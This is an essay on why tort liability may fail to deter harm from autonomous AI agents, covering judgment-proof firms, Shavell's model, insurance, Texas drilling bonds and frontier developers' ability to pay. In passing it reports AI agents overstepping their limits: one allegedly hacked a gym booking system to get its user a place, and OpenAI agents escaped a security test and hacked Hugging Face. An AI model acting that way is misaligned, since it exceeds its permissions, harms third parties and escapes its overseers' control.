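# Why liability may fail for autonomous AI: judgment-proof deployers, diffuse harms and causation gaps

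## How a damages claim is meant to make AI companies careful

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever is responsible for the injury and collect damages, money to cover the loss. A person or company that owes damages is liable. Liability is meant to compensate the injured person and to deter harm. It deters because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it.

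Both purposes now matter for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, without a person approving each step. People already use computers to commit crimes and torts (civil wrongs), and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025, *Fordham Law Review*) expect agents to become increasingly able to do the same things. A damages claim over such an act can achieve little if the defendant cannot pay or cannot be found, if each victim has lost too little to sue, or if nobody can prove what caused the harm. These problems existed before AI agents, but agents make each of them more likely.

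### The parties behind an agent

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class.

Several parties may have contributed to that. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The developer or someone else wrote the scaffold, the software that gives the model memory, instructions, permissions and access to tools. Tools are outside services or programs that the agent can call, such as a browser, a cloud account or a payment system, and each has its own provider. The deployer is the company or private person who set the agent running. A user gives instructions to an agent that someone else deploys. The Australian was the deployer if he ran the agent himself, and only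 a user if a company ran it for him.

One company can fill several of these roles, and the roles can also multiply. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), imagines an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

### What the claimant has to show

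Suppose the customer who lost the place in the class sues. The claimant (the person suing) ordinarily has to establish four things and show that the disputed facts are more likely true than not.

The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty, usually to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position. The defendant must also have breached that duty. A developer might do so by releasing a model that it knew would break into websites, or a scaffold maker by giving the agent permissions it did not need. In a product claim, the claimant shows a defect in the product instead. The claimant must also show causation, meaning that the breach or defect caused the harm. Courts usually test this by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises. The gym customer would struggle to meet this requirement,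 because the loss is the price of one class and many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss where nobody suffered bodily injury or property damage.

How much the claimant must prove about the defendant's conduct depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A common test, which the American judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947, treats a defendant as careless if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The claimant must still prove causation and damage and, in a product case, the defect. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in part to defective products.

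In the United States, AI companies are more likely to be judged under negligence than strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Under negligence, claimants would have to prove fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security. Claimants also don't always need to see inside the model to establish fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

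### How the prospect of paying changes a decision

A company can spend $1 million on testing that would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The testing lowers the expected harm from $5 million to $2 million, so it is worth $3 million to society. If the company is strictly liable and always pays in full, it saves the same $3 million in expected damages, so it buys the testing. The incentive is, if anything, stronger under negligence, because a court would treat skipping the testing as a breach. By testing, the company avoids the full $5 million in expected damages.

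All of this rests on the assumption that the company pays in full whenever it is liable. A simple piece of accounting shows what happens when it does not. For a defendant who, on the true facts, is liable for a harm that has occurred:

**expected payment = chance that victims identify the defendant × chance that they bring a claim × chance that they prove the cause × the smaller of the harm and the defendant's reachable assets**

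Each chance is conditional on the step before it. The second is the chance that victims sue once they know whom to sue, and the third is the chance that they prove the cause once they have sued. Reachable assets are whatever a court could collect in practice, including insurance. The last factor is the smaller of two sums because a victim cannot collect more than the loss, except through punitive damages, or more than the defendant's reachable assets.

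If a harm is $100 million, the defendant has $20 million, and the three chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the expected payment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $20 million, which is $3 million, or 3% of the harm. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not an estimate of how often real claims fail. They show how quickly moderate obstacles compound, since the company's calculation omits 97% of the harm even though none of the three chances is below one half.

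If an accident will cost the company $3 million on average, the $1 million of testing lowers its expected bill under strict liability from $150,000 to $60,000, a saving of $90,000. Under negligence, the testing saves the full $150,000. Both savings are far less than $1 million, so a company that looks only at its legal exposure skips the testing under either rule.

Because the factors multiply, repairing one of them achieves less than one might hope:

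| Change to the illustration | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $3 million | 3% |
| Victims always identify the defendant | $6 million | 6% |
| Victims who identify the defendant always sue | $5 million | 5% |
| Victims who sue always prove the cause | $6 million | 6% |
| The defendant can pay for the whole harm | $15 million | 15% |
| All three chances rise to 1, but assets stay at $20 million | $20 million | 20% |

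Compensation looks worse than the average payment suggests, because no victim receives that average. In the illustration, the victims have a 15% chance of collecting $20 million between them, a fifth of what they lost, and otherwise they collect nothing.

The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers, which give a company further reasons for care. It also leaves out delay, which weakens the incentive because a payment ten years off weighs less in a decision today. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints an exchange from a 2023 Senate hearing in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that litigation can take a decade or more. The formula also applies only if the law makes somebody liable.

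Sometimes every factor is close to 1, and a claim works roughly as the theory of deterrence requires. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. The passenger knew whom to sue and did so, he could point to what the chatbot had told him, and the airline could easily pay.

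### The American argument for liability in place of new rules

In the autumn of 2026, much of American AI policy came to depend on the threat of damages claims to make AI companies careful. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke out of the test system and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow down. He asked the government for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could hold safety talks.

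David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now heads the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in a reply on X he told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his Bloomberg interview the next day, he sided with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that AI companies bear product liability for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe ones. In Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026), Khan emphasized enforcing existing laws.

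Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on CNBC on 21 September that the labs could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to relieve them of liability (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident. He told Congress the same month that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate."

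A Bloomberg report of 10 October brought that last remark to a wide audience. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report as a bet on lawsuits rather than new rules. The earlier statements are more qualified. On CNBC, Bessent refused to shield the labs from liability, which doesn't imply that he thinks liability is enough. Sacks told Bloomberg in September that he would accept narrow rules on transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent. Still, both men wanted to rely mainly on lawsuits.

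The same Bloomberg report carried a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. An agent might do something that would be criminal for a person, he said, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." In an earlier interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he argued that liability may be the best tool available for governing AI, since it adapts to new technology without new legislation. On 30 October, he called for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026).

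An AI agent may cause harm for which nobody is liable. Stanciuc notes that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove against anyone if an agent breaks into a system that neither its developer nor its deployer meant it to enter. A negligence claim may also fail, since both companies may have taken reasonable care. An employer that took reasonable care would still have to pay for a wrong its employee committed on the job, but that rule requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent is not a person who can commit one.

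Other writers think the gap is smaller. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for its software as it would for its staff. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise a Stanford white paper, which argues that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes the belief that AI defeats existing liability law as a kind of technological exceptionalism. These arguments work well against a company that claims, as Air Canada did, that the machine acted on its own. They are weaker, and Weil's warning still holds under negligence, where everyone was careful and the agent did something nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

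Congress is already arguing over which rule to adopt. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley said, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He has since proposed a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they fail to set reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence standard. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

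Marcus wants AI companies to be liable, but sees no reason why that should count against regulation, since aviation has both. If companies can expect to pay for most of the harm they cause, Bessent and Sacks have a serious case for leaving the rest to the courts. If they can expect to pay for closer to 3%, the threat of a lawsuit gives them very little reason to be careful. Changing from negligence to strict liability would not by itself identify a missing deployer or enable one without money to pay.

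## Defendants who owe more than they own

Even if the victims of an accident identify the company responsible, sue it and prove the cause, the company may not have enough money to pay them. Economists and lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applies the term to anyone who cannot pay the full damages they owe, including those who can pay part of them. A company with $20 million that owes $100 million in damages is therefore judgment-proof.

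Large companies can be in this position too. Shavell mentions nightclub fires that cost more than the owner is worth, and drugs whose side effects could exhaust a big manufacturer's assets. Whether a defendant can pay depends on how its assets and insurance compare with the harm it might do. AI agents can greatly increase the harm a small business might do relative to what it can pay. A firm that rents an agent by the month may own little more than a few laptops, yet the agent can act on thousands of accounts belonging to other people.

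A judgment-proof company cannot fully compensate its victims. It also behaves differently before an accident, because a company that can lose at most $20 million has no financial reason to treat a $100 million accident as worse than a $20 million one.

### Shavell's model

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in a simple model of a company that might injure strangers. The company chooses how many dollars, x, to spend on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident costs the victims a fixed sum, L, and they can do nothing to prevent it. The company has assets of y.

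Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

**x + p(x)L**

That means spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Economists call this the efficient level of care. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for the whole harm faces the same sum as society and makes the same choice. If y is smaller than L, the company can lose only y, so it minimises something else:

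**x + p(x)y**

When a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, precautions cost it just as much but save it less. If its assets are a fifth of the harm, a precaution that prevents $5 of expected harm saves the company only $1. It will skip any precaution that prevents less than $5 of harm per dollar spent, including many that prevent much more harm than they cost.

This version of the formula describes a risk-neutral company, which cares only about its average result. Shavell also covers risk-averse companies, which would give up some money to avoid a gamble. In his model, a company with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. Above a certain level, care rises with assets.

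Negligence differs from strict liability because a company that takes efficient care owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Shavell assumes that courts set the legal standard at the efficient level. The poorest companies still ignore the standard and behave as they would under strict liability. But companies above a certain level of assets take full care, and that level is lower than the harm they might cause.

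### How rich a company must be before it takes care

Suppose a company runs AI agents with access to its clients' payment systems, and there is a 1% chance that an agent will cause an accident costing other people $100 million. For $0.5 million, the company can add checks that cut the chance to 0.2%. The checks are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm by $0.8 million, from $1 million to $0.2 million.

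Whether the company buys the checks depends on what it owns. The table gives its expected cost, which is the price of any checks it buys plus the average damages it will pay.

| Company's assets | Without the checks, either rule | With the checks, strict liability | With the checks, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.20 million | $0.54 million | $0.50 million |
| $55 million | $0.55 million | $0.61 million | $0.50 million |
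| $80 million | $0.80 million | $0.66 million | $0.50 million |
| $100 million | $1.00 million | $0.70 million | $0.50 million |

A company with $20 million skips the checks under both negligence and strict liability. One with $55 million buys them under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with $80 million buys them under both.

Under strict liability, the checks reduce the company's chance of losing everything by 0.8 percentage points. This saves it 0.8% of its assets on average, which is more than $0.5 million only if its assets exceed $62.5 million. Under negligence, the same checks remove the whole 1% chance of having to pay, even though a 0.2% risk of an accident remains. This saves 1% of its assets on average, so the threshold drops to $50 million.

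This advantage of negligence depends on courts' ability to recognise carelessness. Suppose claimants who sue a company for skipping the checks have only a 50% chance of persuading a court that reasonable care required those checks. Skipping them then costs the company 0.5% of its assets on average, and the threshold doubles to $100 million. Strict liability would do better in that case. The case is realistic for AI agents while safety standards are unsettled.

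### Whether to run the agent at all

Besides choosing how carefully to run its agents, which economists call the care level, the company chooses whether to run them and how many, which they call the activity level. In a driving example from Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the care level is how cautiously somebody drives each mile, and the activity level is how many miles they drive.

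Suppose running the agents is worth $0.3 million to the company with $20 million, before accident costs. If it skips the checks, it expects to pay $0.2 million in damages, so it runs the agents for an expected gain of $0.1 million. Society would lose even if the company were careful, because the checks and the remaining risk together cost $0.7 million. Without the checks, the expected harm is $1 million, and the victims bear the $0.8 million that the company doesn't pay.

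Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. It may build a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than the $100 million it owns.

A negligence rule does not correct this. Even a company with $200 million will run the agents too often, because once it has paid $0.5 million for the checks, it can ignore the remaining $0.2 million of expected harm. It will run the agents whenever they are worth more than $0.5 million to it, although they cost society $0.7 million. Strict liability would make this company count the full $0.7 million, but it cannot do the same for a company with $20 million.

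The prospect of losing customers may deter a company when the threat of damages does not. According to Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, market forces add to the pressure of liability mainly where a product injures its buyers and the risks are small. A client whose payments go astray can take its business elsewhere, but a company loses no sale when its agent empties the bank account of someone who was never a customer. A shortage of assets therefore weakens a company's incentive to take care most when its agent harms outsiders on a large scale.

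### Why the company does not buy insurance

Full liability insurance could solve the activity problem. At a fair price, it would cost the company $1 million without the checks, or $0.2 million with them. The company would spend at least $0.7 million in total, so it would no longer run agents worth only $0.3 million to it.

But the company will not buy the policy voluntarily. Its expected cost without insurance is $0.2 million. Four fifths of the premium for $100 million of cover would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear, so the company has no financial reason to buy that part of the cover. More generally, Shavell proves that a risk-neutral company whose assets are smaller than the harm buys no liability insurance under strict liability, even at a fair price.

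A risk-averse company may buy insurance once it has enough assets to protect. Shavell finds that if the insurer can observe the company's care and adjust the premium accordingly, the company buys full cover and takes efficient care. If the insurer can't, the company buys only partial cover and generally takes too little care, because part of the loss falls on somebody else. An insurer can easily check whether a power plant has installed a safety device, but it may not know how well the operators are trained. With AI agents, an insurer could probably verify that a person must approve large payments, but it would find it harder to judge whether the company had tested its agents thoroughly.

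In Shavell's model, no company buys insurance under a negligence rule, because taking care is a cheaper way to avoid liability. Shavell adds that companies might buy it if they were unsure how a court would rule, as AI companies are. Even so, the companies least able to pay have the weakest reason to insure, which is why several reformers want to make insurance compulsory.

### When care uses up the victims' money

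Shavell assumed that care does not reduce the assets left to pay damages. That is reasonable if care means paying attention, but less so if it means buying software or hiring testers. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, dropped the assumption and found that under strict liability, a company that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, and that richer companies are not necessarily more careful.

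*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains why a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes may still spend too much on care. If an accident would take everything the company owns, any money it had not spent on care would go to the victims. With an accident probability of p, a dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − p dollars on average, and the victims subsidise the rest. When the company's assets are close to the size of the harm, this subsidy can outweigh the effect of its limited exposure and push its spending above the efficient level. The poorest companies still take too little care, partly because they have so little to spend.

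For rare accidents, the subsidy is small. In the worked example, it lowers the threshold under strict liability from $62.5 million to about $62.4 million, because the company that buys the checks has only a 0.2% chance of an accident. If the chance were 30%, a dollar of care would cost the company 70 cents. Beard's result is more relevant to agents that often cause moderately large losses than to agents that are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

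Economists also disagree about which liability rule works better once care costs money. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces efficient care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) concludes that strict liability produces more care. In the worked example, negligence keeps its advantage, and its threshold stays at $50 million.

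### Precautions that limit the damage

The checks in the example make an accident less likely, but a company can also limit the damage an accident does by capping what an agent may spend, restricting the number of accounts it can reach or installing a quick way to shut it down. Judgment-proof companies have even less reason to take these precautions than to run the checks.

In *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003), Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that a company facing strict liability makes an all-or-nothing choice about precautions that reduce the size of the harm. If it can afford to pay for the harm, it may take the efficient amount. If it decides to risk insolvency, it takes none, because an accident will take everything it owns however large the harm is. In an example from their later work, a company has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident,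 and cutting back on precautions doubles the harm from 120 to 240. The expected loss to society rises from 12 to 24, but the company's expected payment stays at 10.

Suppose the company running agents could spend $0.5 million on a shutdown system that would reduce a $100 million accident to $30 million. With a 1% chance of an accident, the system would prevent $0.7 million of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. Under strict liability, the company with $20 million gains nothing from the system because an accident would cost it all $20 million either way. Only a company with at least $80 million would buy it. Under negligence, the threshold is again $50 million, provided that courts treat the system as part of reasonable care.

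A company that expects to escape detection half the time still has some reason to limit the damage, because it pays more for a bigger accident whenever it is caught. A judgment-proof company loses that incentive once the damage exceeds its assets, because it pays the same amount however much worse the accident gets.

A company that could become insolvent may also replace measures that limit harm with measures that make an accident less likely, according to Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (2006). They compare this to a shipowner choosing between radar, which helps a ship avoid a collision, and lifeboats, which save people after one. An owner who would be bankrupt after any collision may overspend on radar and carry no lifeboats. This can happen even if the owner could have paid for the damage after taking both precautions. An AI company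 with the same incentives might test its agents at length before release but spend little on stopping one that goes wrong, so its testing budget would be a poor measure of its overall safety.

### Keeping assets out of reach

The calculations so far take a company's assets as given, but companies can also arrange their finances so that victims can collect less. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents rose by 41%. Each taxi needed a medallion, a licence worth about $275,000, which might have paid for a serious injury. Many owners had borrowed so heavily against their medallions that little was left for an accident victim to seize. Owners of large fleets had also divided their taxis among small companies, each with two or three medallions. Most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance.

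Courts sometimes ignore such a division and hold a company's owners liable for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they don't do this merely because the company has too little money. Che and Spier cite a famous 1966 case in which a taxi business had placed each cab in a separate corporation. The court refused to pierce the veil because thin finances alone were not enough to justify it.

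The loans work because, when a business fails, a lender whose loan is secured by a particular asset can take that asset before accident victims receive anything. Che and Spier illustrate this with an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion and earns $200 from it. The taxi has a one in ten chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims share the $200. If the victims were paid first, they would receive $500. The lender would then charge more interest to cover its risk, and the entrepreneur's expected profit would fall from $180 to $150. The secured loan thus moves $30 of expected value from the victims to the entrepreneur.

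For a loan of a given size, securing the loan leaves less for victims but can also make the taxi safer. Suppose the entrepreneur can lower the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% through effort that they value at $18. With the cheaper secured loan, they would lose $200 in an accident, so the effort reduces their expected loss by $20 and they make it. With the more expensive unsecured loan, they would lose only $167, so the effort reduces their expected loss by less than $17 and they don't make it.

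But the entrepreneur can also choose the size of the loan. By borrowing against the $200 of earnings too, and then spending or hiding the cash, the entrepreneur can leave the business with nothing to lose and so no reason to take care. Che and Spier conclude that companies will take on more secured debt than is good for society, and that simply paying victims before other creditors would weaken the incentive to be careful.

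AI companies can use the same methods. A developer could borrow against its computing equipment, or place its riskiest agents in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A deployer that rents its model, tools and computing power may not need to do either, because it already has few assets for a victim to seize.

### Do companies really behave like this?

Researchers have not yet tested these predictions on AI agents. The evidence comes mostly from companies that handle toxic materials or drill for oil.

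The earlier of the two main studies, Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), concerns illnesses that appear many years after a worker's exposure to a hazard. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that large companies would respond to the threat of claims by giving dangerous work to small ones, which might no longer exist when the workers fell ill. They tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability became stricter. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies outsourcing risky activities.

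If that is right, stricter liability for AI agents could move some of them to companies with less money. But the only evidence in the study that large companies decided to get rid of their risks is the pattern of entry, and small firms might enter a hazardous industry for other reasons when liability changes its costs and prices. Later work is mixed. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, which found that the oil industry had, overall, brought more operations in-house as liability increased. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of pollution under American state laws on hazardous waste, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

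Long delays are central to Ringleb and Wiggins's argument, but many harms caused by AI agents would come to light quickly. A company has far less time to wind itself up if its agent empties a bank account than if its factory causes cancer 20 years later. It may still have too little money to pay for the harm when it happens.

The pollution study also found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of toxic releases, once the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted the rule. The threat of damages can therefore improve an industry's behaviour even when some of its firms are partly shielded from paying them.

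### What happened when Texas made drillers post bonds

The most detailed evidence comes from Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Oil and gas wells can pollute water if their owners do not seal them after use. A small driller can avoid that expense, and any damages, by going bankrupt. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee against these costs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the bond's price partly by a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, so a poor and careless company faced a higher premium.

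The requirement took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not postpone the expense by choosing a later one. Boomhower compared outcomes before and after the change, using records of about 8,000 companies for some of the main estimates.

| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
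|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in the year it took effect | About 5 to 7 percentage points more, from a base of roughly 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of companies | About 5% lower |
| Wells abandoned per lease by small companies that left | About two thirds lower |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | About 23% lower |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | 69% lower, or 51% lower when compared with Louisiana |

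The smallest companies reacted most. In the year the requirement took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%, and violations among large drillers did not noticeably change either. Shavell's model would predict this, because large companies could already expect to pay for their own damage.

Small drillers appear to have taken more care and reduced their activity. They committed fewer violations, many produced less, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

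Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change in its rules. The share of companies leaving the industry rose 7.5 percentage points more in Texas, so a national change in the oil business is an unlikely cause. The blowout figures deserve more caution because they cover the whole state and Boomhower could not reliably match each blowout to a company. A small driller may also have left because it could not afford the bond, even if it had always been careful.

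The study is good evidence that companies with little to lose take risks they would avoid if more of their money were at stake, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI. Texas regulators know where the state's wells are and who is licensed to operate them, and insurers can look up a driller's past violations. Sealing a well usually costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Insurers have no comparable information about an AI agent set up last month, and they would struggle to estimate what its worst accident might cost.

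The bonds did not end the problem in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 wells in the state had no established owner because the company responsible was bankrupt or had ceased to exist. The way wells are sold also makes this more likely. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examined hundreds of thousands of transfers of American wells between 1992 and 2023. Wells often changed hands as they aged and earned less, and the least valuable ones were especially likely to go to companies with low revenues.

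Old wells that changed hands produced about as much in later years as similar wells that did not, and their new owners were less likely to seal them. This would be expected if some sellers were passing on the future bill for sealing a well to a buyer who might never pay it. It is harder to explain if small companies were simply better at running old wells cheaply. An AI developer could do something similar by leaving its riskiest uses to small deployers. If the law held only the deployer liable, the developer could profit from selling access to the agent while victims sued a company that could pay them almost nothing.

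## Whether AI companies could pay for a catastrophe

A $100 million accident would ruin a company with $20 million in assets, but it would hardly affect the largest AI developers. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, which is more than $60 million a day. Only a much larger harm could make such a company judgment-proof.

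### How large the harm might be

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two past disasters as reference points. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman chose them because somebody could use an AI system to attack infrastructure on an even larger scale, or to spread a more contagious and deadlier virus. He concludes that no single AI company is likely to be able to pay for such a disaster.

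Both figures measure what a disaster cost, which may be far more than courts would award. Much of the pandemic's cost was lost business, and many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. A developer responsible for another pandemic might therefore owe much less than $16 trillion, though still an enormous sum. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded a hypothetical $1 million for each death, the total would be $1 trillion.

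Trout tests whether each frontier developer, a company that trains the most advanced models, could absorb a $20 billion judgment. He bases this figure on the insurance market and takes no position on how large an AI catastrophe would be. The largest property and casualty policies he found, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several policies, but he thinks none has more than $20 billion of cover in total, and he treats that as the limit of commercial insurance.

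### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay. According to Trout, each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. More recent figures don't change his answer for Google. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among companies outside banking, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. This implies that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had less cash than Anthropic, but they could borrow against their large, profitable businesses.

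Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion judgment with less than a fifth of its reserves. At the end of June 2026, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to Tully, or $131 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Trout had earlier grouped it with the startups that a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt, although he thought it was the one most likely to raise more money.

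Anthropic has more money now. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that its November share sale raised $81.3 billion. That doesn't necessarily bring its reserves above $200 billion, because existing shareholders were also selling, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company receives nothing from their shares.

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. Its revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), so a $20 billion judgment would have exceeded a year's sales. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and spent only $46 million on equipment and other long-term assets in a quarter. The lack of debt would help victims, because fewer lenders would compete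 with them for its assets. But a company that buys so little equipment may own little that a court could sell. In June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI could probably raise $20 billion from investors, unless the event that led to the judgment had frightened them away.

For xAI, Trout pointed to its Colossus supercomputer and the wealth of its founder, Elon Musk. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts, so victims could not count on his fortune. xAI has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News. Whether victims could claim that money would depend on which company in the group was liable.

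Trout includes Mistral, Cohere and Imbue among the smaller developers that a $20 billion judgment would plausibly bankrupt. He also predicted that the startups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. Anthropic stopped being judgment-proof in about a year, but could become so again if its revenue fails to keep up with its commitments.

### What victims could collect from a trillion-dollar company

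*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at the offering price at $1.5 trillion. The next day it briefly passed $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). Both figures are the share price multiplied by the number of shares. They mostly reflect the future profits investors expect, and a court cannot seize profits the company has not made.

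The company could try to sell new shares to pay its victims, but a catastrophe large enough to require this would also make the shares less attractive. Trout writes that after a large judgment, OpenAI's investors might put in more money, or they might all try to sell at once, in which case the company could soon be bankrupt.

Much of what an AI company owns is also hard to turn into cash. Trout lists algorithms, branding and the knowledge of its staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. In a bankruptcy reorganisation, victims might receive shares instead of money, but their value would depend on what the business was worth after the disaster. Weil notes that a court may also struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injuries occurred.

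In a bankruptcy, victims would also have to share the company's assets with other creditors. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, according to Tully, and cannot cancel about $441 billion of that. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppose Anthropic owed its victims $125 billion and went bankrupt with $122 billion in cash. If its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would receive about 22 cents on the dollar, or $27 billion.

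That calculation is pessimistic, because the suppliers could reduce their claims by renting their computers to somebody else, and the company would have other assets to sell. If the suppliers' claims came to a quarter of the $441 billion, the victims would receive about $65 billion from the cash, still only a little over half of what the court had awarded them.

### What insurance adds

Even $20 billion of insurance would add only about a sixth to Anthropic's June reserves, and the company may have far less coverage than that. Its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The policies may have excluded some of the claims, or their limits may have been too low. Anthropic has also granted uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other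 parties with no upper limit. After a disaster, claims under those promises could compete with the victims' claims.

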